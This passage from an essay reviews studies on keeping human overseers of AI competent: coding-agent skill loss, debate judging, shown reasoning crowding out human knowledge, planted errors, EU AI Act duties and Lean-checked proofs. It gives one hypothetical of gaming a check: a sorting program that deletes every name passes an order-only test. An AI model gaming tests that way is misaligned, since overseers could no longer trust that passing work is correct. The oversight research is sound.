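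Students who used the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but understood their code much less well (by more than 0.8 standard deviations). Everyone then had to add features using only the limited chatbot. The agent group did slightly better, apparently because they started with more complete games. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

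Some questions matter less for oversight than others. Students had to recall, without looking, which functions were in their code, whereas an overseer can usually open the file. Agent users did worse on three of the four types of question, but not on predicting how the website would behave if a piece of code changed, which is arguably the best test of understanding.

The study also showed that you can't always tell from finished work who is able to check it. Novices using the agent submitted code about as accurate as that of more skilled students, but understood it less. A manager who looked only at the websites couldn't have told which students to put in charge of checking the agent.

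### Judging a debate between AIs

Overseeing a system that knows more than you do is harder still. One proposal is AI debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge decides which is right. The judge may be unable to find the flaw in an argument, but the opposing AI has a reason to point it out.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people and several AI models as judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false claims about subjects such as supersonic aircraft. Judges chose the claim they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Other judges instead heard from a single AI adviser assigned to argue for either the true claim or the false one.

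| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement among people who read a debate is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.028). But they began below 50%, so guessing at random would also have raised their accuracy to about 50%. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, so the 95% interval for their final accuracy is about 47% to 68%. They finished nine points above the people with a single adviser, but the rough interval for that difference is −6 to +24 points. So debate helped people abandon false beliefs, but it is less clear that it made them reliable judges, or better judges than a single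 adviser would have.

The title could also mislead readers about the AI judges. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to gain from reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not statistically significant, and even after reading them it was right far more often than the people were. But Gemma, a small model, clearly did worse after reading them.

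People had some sense of when to doubt their verdicts. Across the experiments in which individuals judged a debate on the same claim, 61% were right afterwards, compared with 75% of those who were at least 85% sure. An organisation could therefore send the less confident verdicts to someone else.

### Better verdicts or better judges?

The study by Carro and colleagues can't show whether people get better at judging debates, because each person judged only one. In one version, the researchers followed the debate with a question about a related claim. For example, someone might read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. People got 58% of these questions right, which was not distinguishable from guessing. Even a clearly higher score would not have shown that they had become better judges, because someone who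 has learned that supersonic airliners existed can answer both questions without judging arguments any better.

Judges who read many debates would see many good objections and might start to think of such objections themselves. But Kuhn's pupils learned to argue by producing objections, while a debate judge only has to choose between objections that AIs have produced. She might instead come to rely on the opposing AI to find the flaws. That would be a problem if both AIs missed the same flaw, since neither would mention it.

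Researchers could test this by having some people judge 50 debates and others judge 50 arguments from a single AI, telling both groups after each verdict whether they were right. Everyone would then evaluate new arguments without an opposing debater to help. The result should matter to an organisation whose overseers will sometimes have to work alone, but perhaps not to one that only needs better verdicts and can always run a debate.

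### Showing the AI's reasoning

An AI can also show how it reached its answer, which should make mistakes easier to find. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether this helps people who know something the AI doesn't.

In one study, 752 people decided which job candidates to hire. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this rating. Participants made their own decision first, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. Depending on their group, they saw no reasoning from the AI, a brief explanation or a long one.

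| Reasoning shown | Final decisions that agreed with the AI, when people knew more | Gain in accuracy from the extra rating, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 18.2 |
| Brief | 81.3% | 16.2 |
| Long | 81.7% | 15.0 |

People who saw the reasoning agreed with the AI more, although they knew the AI lacked the most important fact. They also gained less from knowing that fact themselves. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning crowded out people's own knowledge.

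The effect is real but small, since people in every group still made good use of the extra rating. Part of it may arise because seeing the reasoning made people slightly more accurate when they and the AI had the same information, which left them less room to improve later. Participants also received no feedback between decisions. An overseer who found out each week which candidates had done well might learn when to ignore the AI's reasoning.

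Still, the result is a reason to doubt that transparency is enough. The AI's reasoning can be sensible and still omit the one thing that should change the decision, and a reader has to notice what is missing.

### What might keep overseers competent

Overseers could record their own answer before seeing the AI's. Shen and Tamkin cite work by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people think before they accepted advice reduced over-reliance. In the hiring experiment, everyone judged first, but seeing the AI's reasoning still made them agree with the AI more. The effect might have been larger if they hadn't judged first. There is less evidence that judging first builds skill. Graduate students who had to commit to a position before consulting an AI did not become noticeably better critical thinkers.

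Judging first also leaves a record. After a few hundred cases, an organisation can see how often the overseer was right on her own, how sure she was, and whether she tends to change right answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's. This works only if someone eventually finds out the correct answers.

**Regular practice without AI.** Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. For an AI overseer, a set of old cases with known outcomes could serve as the simulator. Of these remedies, practice has the best support. Decades of research show that people remember what they practise retrieving, and the programmers who had to fix their own errors learned more about Trio. But this evidence comes mostly from people acquiring skills, so we can't use it to determine how much practice an expert needs to keep a skill.

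People also have to actually practice without AI. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about a quarter still did, despite stricter warnings. An employee with a deadline would have even more reason to use it.

**Planted errors.** Suppose an AI makes one mistake in 200 cases and an overseer checks 40 cases a day. She will see about one real mistake a week, and if she misses it, perhaps nobody will find out. If her employer plants two errors a day, she gets ten more chances a week to practise and can learn immediately whether she caught each one. After four weeks, the employer might know that she caught 24 of 40, or 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 75%.

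Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer too. Her concern is reasonable, but distrust can be selective. Participants in *Learning to Trust* came to reject most of an overconfident AI's wrong answers but few of its right ones. An employer that plants errors could also tell overseers it does so, and reveal each error before it causes harm.

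No experiment described here tested planted errors on people who oversee AI. The obvious difficulty is making the errors realistic, since someone who learns to catch wrong dates and misplaced decimal points may still miss a subtle flaw in an argument. Planted errors therefore seem most useful for measuring whether overseers are paying attention, and less certain to teach them to reason.

In the high-school maths trial, AI hints instead of answers didn't improve learning, but they avoided most or all of the harm from plain GPT-4, so they are a sensible choice for training new overseers. They are less practical on the job, because an organisation that uses AI to process loan applications, for example, wants finished decisions for the overseer to check.

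These remedies could be combined. A trainee might learn with hints, then spend part of each week on old cases without AI, while planted errors show whether the practice is enough. This is a guess based on separate pieces of evidence, and someone would have to test the combination.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring or credit decisions. It places duties on the companies that make these systems (providers) and the organisations that use them (deployers), rather than on the overseers themselves.

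The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a way that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for problems and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Bauer Group's *Human Oversight*, a company guide to the article, adds that they must be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system.

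These duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments adopted in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for many high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by existing product rules. Many systems already on the market by the 2027 date will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them.

Article 4, on "AI literacy", already applies to providers and deployers generally, but the same amendments weakened it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that a strict duty to ensure literacy was a burden, particularly for smaller companies. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy among staff who work with AI. They need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual", according to a new sentence quoted by 9am.works, a site for freelancers.

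An employer could therefore meet Article 4 with a good training course without finding out whether anyone can catch a mistake. Article 14 is more demanding, but being aware of automation bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. Participants in the hiring experiment knew what the AI was missing and still agreed with it more when they saw its reasoning. The Act separately requires deployers of high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training, which comes closer to what the evidence suggests they need. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how to check whether oversight is effective. One way would be to test whether overseers catch planted errors.

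### When a machine can do the checking

Sometimes an overseer doesn't need to be able to find the mistake, because software can. The program Lean checks every step of a mathematical proof written in its formal language. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof, including a version for Lean, of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described it that month in *The Mathocalypse*. In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing, also with a Lean certificate.

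A mathematician who could never have found a gap in either proof can still be confident that there isn't one. This is a good answer to Bainbridge's "impossible task", because instead of outperforming the machine, she has to make sure that the statement Lean checked is the one she meant.

Deciding what to check can still be difficult. Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of names, and writes a test that checks whether the output is in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name would pass, since an empty list is never out of order. The overseer can prevent this without reading the program, but only if she realises that the test should also check that all the names are still there. Ordinary software tests are also weaker than proofs because they cover only the cases that someone thought to include.

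Even so, where good tests exist, requiring people to understand every line of code may waste their time. The students with the coding agent understood less but built more complete games, and someone who only wanted to play the game would prefer theirs. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of software engineers, suggests that reading code is becoming less relevant to their work as they trust AI-written code more. That could be a sensible response to better tools or a sign of complacency, and we can't tell which from a survey of how engineers work.

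An organisation might therefore do better to make more of its AI's work checkable by software than to train people to check it by eye. But software can't verify that a loan is wise, that a diagnosis fits a patient's history or that a policy is fair. It can check the arithmetic, and a person still has to judge the rest. If software takes over the easy checks, the ones left for people will be harder on average, and people will have had less practice.

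How much human understanding matters also depends on what the work is for. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It accepts that AI can now solve major problems, but argues that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. A bank that wants software to add up its accounts can reasonably disagree in its own case, because it only needs the right total. For mathematicians, a checked proof can be a starting point for learning, and human experts have already worked through and understood the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture.
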